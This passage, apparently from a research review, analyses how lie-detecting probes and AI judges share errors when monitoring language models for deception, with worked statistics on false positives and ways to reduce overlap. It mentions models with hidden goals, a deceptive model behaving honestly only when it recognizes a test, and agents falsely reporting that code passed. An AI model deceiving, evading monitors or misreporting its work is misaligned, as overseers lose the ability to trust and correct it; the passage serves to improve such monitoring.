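When a probe and a behavioural check both flag a response, whether they are both wrong can depend on how a lie is defined. Smith and colleagues discuss a test from MASK in which a model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. MASK labels the denial as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

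A probe and a judge may well both flag this answer. Von Klinski and colleagues would count both flags as correct, because they define a lie by what the model says in its ordinary role, and users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. If fiction counts as honest, both flags are false positives. Researchers therefore have to agree on what counts as a lie before they can measure how often the two tests make the same errors.

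The definition of deception also affects which cases both tests miss. When *AgentDecept* counted concealment and evasive answers as deception, as well as false statements, the share of deceptive transcripts caught fell from 57 to 36 per cent at the same false positive rate. A judge that looks only for false statements would miss many of the same omissions.

A statement that researchers label a lie may be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make it drop that identity, but after MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the first instruction changed what Gemini believed, its claim to be Qwen was honest, and a probe and a follow-up question should both classify it that way. Researchers who had labelled the claim a lie would then wrongly count it as a lie that both tests missed.

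Labels often come from language models, which creates another link with the judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to decide which of an agent's steps served its secret task. For their models with hidden goals, they kept only lies that a monitor could detect in the model's written reasoning. This makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting test set can't be used to measure how often a judge misses lies that the model never writes about. Smith and colleagues warn that all such lies are labelled honest when labels are based on written reasoning.

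A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher for those from MASK but rarely for those from real users. A deceptive model that behaved honestly whenever it recognized a test would pass both the probe and the behavioural check. Both results would be correct for the test responses, but an auditor who used either to judge how the model behaves elsewhere would be wrong, in both cases because the model had recognized the test.

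### Language models make similar mistakes

When the behavioural check is a second language model, its mistakes may resemble those of the model it monitors or of the model that supplied the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using results for 349 models on 12,032 questions and for 71 models on another 14,042.

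In the first set, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had guessed at random. In the second set, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared company and design.

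These percentages can't be used as second-stage false positive rates. When two honesty tests both wrongly call a response a lie, they agree automatically, because a yes-or-no test has only one wrong answer. A second-stage rate would have to measure how often both tests are wrong. The results do show that choosing models from different companies does not make their mistakes unrelated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

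similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity here is measured against what chance would produce for two independent models with the same accuracies.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

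Honesty checks can sometimes benefit when the judge shares the monitored model's beliefs. If the model sincerely believes something false, a judge with the same belief will not mistake the error for a lie, but a judge with different knowledge might. A good probe should not flag a sincere error, so its false positives need not coincide with that second judge's. The greater danger is that a similar judge will accept false claims the model has learned to make, as with the politically sensitive questions.

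Studies of panels of AI judges measure something closer to phi. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, or 51 in total, when independence would predict fewer than one. The study converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation],

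where n is the actual number. The nine judges are worth only 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the figure at 3.5 for a panel of ten.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product information for online shops, found a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families. If a probe and a judge were as closely correlated, the second stage in the million-response example would have a false positive rate of about 50 per cent and a PPV of only 13 per cent. A probe and a judge are probably less alike than two judges, because the probe doesn't process the text in the same way, but nobody has shown how much less.

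### When the judge copies the probe

In a simple model of shared errors, the judge sometimes copies the first test's verdict. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Agentic Security* for automated security testing, where software tries to get forbidden answers from an AI model and a scorer decides whether each attempt succeeded.

In one illustration, 5 per cent of attempts succeed. The scorer flags 90 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, so 14 per cent of the attempts it flags are successes, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). An independent judge that flags 85 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures has a likelihood ratio of 8.5, which raises the PPV to 57 per cent for attempts that both flag.

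Suppose instead that the judge copies the first verdict with probability r, and otherwise decides independently, with a sensitivity of s₂ and a false positive rate of f₂. Everything sent to the judge has already been flagged, so copying always means flagging it again. The judge's likelihood ratio among flagged cases is therefore

[r + (1 − r) × s₂] ÷ [r + (1 − r) × f₂].

The second stage's likelihood ratio ranges from the usual s₂ ÷ f₂ with no copying to 1 with complete copying, at which point the second stage adds no information. If the judge in the illustration copies the scorer 60 per cent of the time, its likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to about 1.5, and the PPV falls to 19 per cent.

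Noumi and colleagues define copying slightly differently, as the judge repeating the first test's verdict on cases that test got wrong. Their claim that the ratio falls to exactly 1 does not follow from that definition. The judge would repeat every false positive but still clear 15 per cent of the true positives, so the ratio would fall to 0.85 and the second stage would lower the PPV. The ratio reaches 1 only if the judge copies the verdict on every flagged case.

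When the judge's own false positive rate is low, a little copying causes most of the drop in its likelihood ratio. In the million-response example, copying 18 per cent of the time raises the second-stage false positive rate from 2 to 20 per cent and lowers the judge's likelihood ratio from 40 to about 4.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to copy the probe on any flagged response. In practice, a judge may repeat most of the probe's errors on fiction and hardly any elsewhere. Under the formula's assumption, adding a second judge with the same rates would reduce the 1,998 honest responses on the list to about 400. If most of the shared errors are on fiction, as in the earlier example, about 1,080 would remain.

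### How to measure the overlap

The direct method is to run both tests on the same labelled responses and report the second-stage false positive rate. If the probe flags 1 per cent of honest responses, it must be run on about 30,000 of them to produce 300 false positives, and the judge needs to check only those 300.

If the judge clears all 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. In the million-response example, the PPV would then be at least 88 per cent if the other rates are right. If the judge wrongly flags 6 of the 300, the rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, and the PPV between about 64 and 89 per cent. If it wrongly flags 60, the rate is probably between about 16 and 25 per cent, and the PPV between about 23 and 32 per cent. A sample of 300 is therefore enough to tell independent errors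 from a serious overlap.

Measuring shared errors requires very accurate labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels in their training data are wrong, which is low for such a large collection. But suppose that the same share of 100,000 responses labelled as honest are really lies, and that the probe and the judge err independently. Together they would flag about 560 of the mislabelled lies and only 20 honest responses. The measured second-stage false positive rate would be 34 per cent, although the true rate is 2 per cent. Someone should therefore check every response that both tests flag before counting it as a shared error.

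The honest responses also have to resemble those in real use. A sample of everyday requests may contain little fiction, sarcasm or disobedience, so developers can collect extra examples of each, measure the second-stage rate separately for each kind, and weight the results by how often the probe flags that kind in real use.

To calculate the phi coefficient, researchers can give the judge a random sample of the honest responses that the probe passed, which also avoids verification bias. They should apply both tests to the same unit, such as a single response or a whole transcript, so that the results can go in one table.

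Some responses may get no verdict from the judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that monitors run through commercial services did worse than the best open models because the services blocked some requests. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting responses without a verdict separately. Counting them as honest would hide lies, and counting them as lies would lower the PPV.

### Ways to reduce the overlap

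The most direct remedy is to tune the judge on honest responses that the probe wrongly flagged, because those are the ones the judge has to clear. Developers also need a separate set to test the judge, and collecting 300 of these false positives for each set would take about 60,000 honest responses. If they later retrain the probe, it may make different errors, so they would have to test the judge again.

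Tuning can also make the judge too lenient. A judge that clears anything that looks like fiction will also clear lies that look like fiction. Suppose tuning lowers the second-stage false positive rate from 20 to 5 per cent and the judge's sensitivity from 80 to 70 per cent. The PPV would rise from 28 to 57 per cent, but the number of lies on the final list would fall from 760 to 665.

Developers can apply the same idea to the probe. von Klinski and colleagues trained theirs partly on examples in which the model had to answer wrongly to follow its instructions. Their probe had an area under the curve of 0.98 for answers placed after the character instruction, compared with 0.89 for a similar probe trained without those examples.

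Its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive because the researchers designed the training data to remove that error. They also expect other misleading cues to remain. On one Gemma model, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such cues, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character instruction.

Using a judge from another model family is easier, but the benefit is uncertain. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that differences in family, prompt or training seed did not explain most shared errors. A judge from a different family is most useful when the problem is specific to a developer, such as censorship, and won't help with text that confuses most models.

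Developers can also combine the two scores instead of giving each test its own cut-off. A response that the probe flags weakly would then need a higher score from the judge than one that the probe flags strongly. Developers can set the weights by training a logistic regression on labelled responses, which will give less weight to a score that mostly repeats the other.

The gain from combining scores still depends on their correlation. Suppose two equally accurate tests produce bell-shaped scores with correlation r among both honest and deceptive responses. Their best combination increases the distance between the average honest and deceptive scores, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of √[2 ÷ (1 + r)] compared with either test alone. This factor is 1.41 for independent scores, 1.22 for a correlation of 0.34 and 1.03 for a correlation of 0.9. Combining scores uses the available information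 better, but an honest response that scores very high on both tests will still look deceptive.

Checking facts outside the model adds new information. If an agent says its code passed a test, a developer can run the test again. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent was playing a role or on how the judge reads the transcript. But a failed test shows only that the statement was false, and the agent may have made an honest mistake.

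Such checks are also impossible for many lies. No record outside the model shows whether it has a hidden goal or believes what it says. Suppose a developer can check half of the 2,758 responses left on the list when the second-stage false positive rate is 20 per cent, and the check flags 95 per cent of lies and 2 per cent of honest responses. The PPV would rise from 28 to 42 per cent. Nearly all the honest responses still on the list would be ones the developer could not check.
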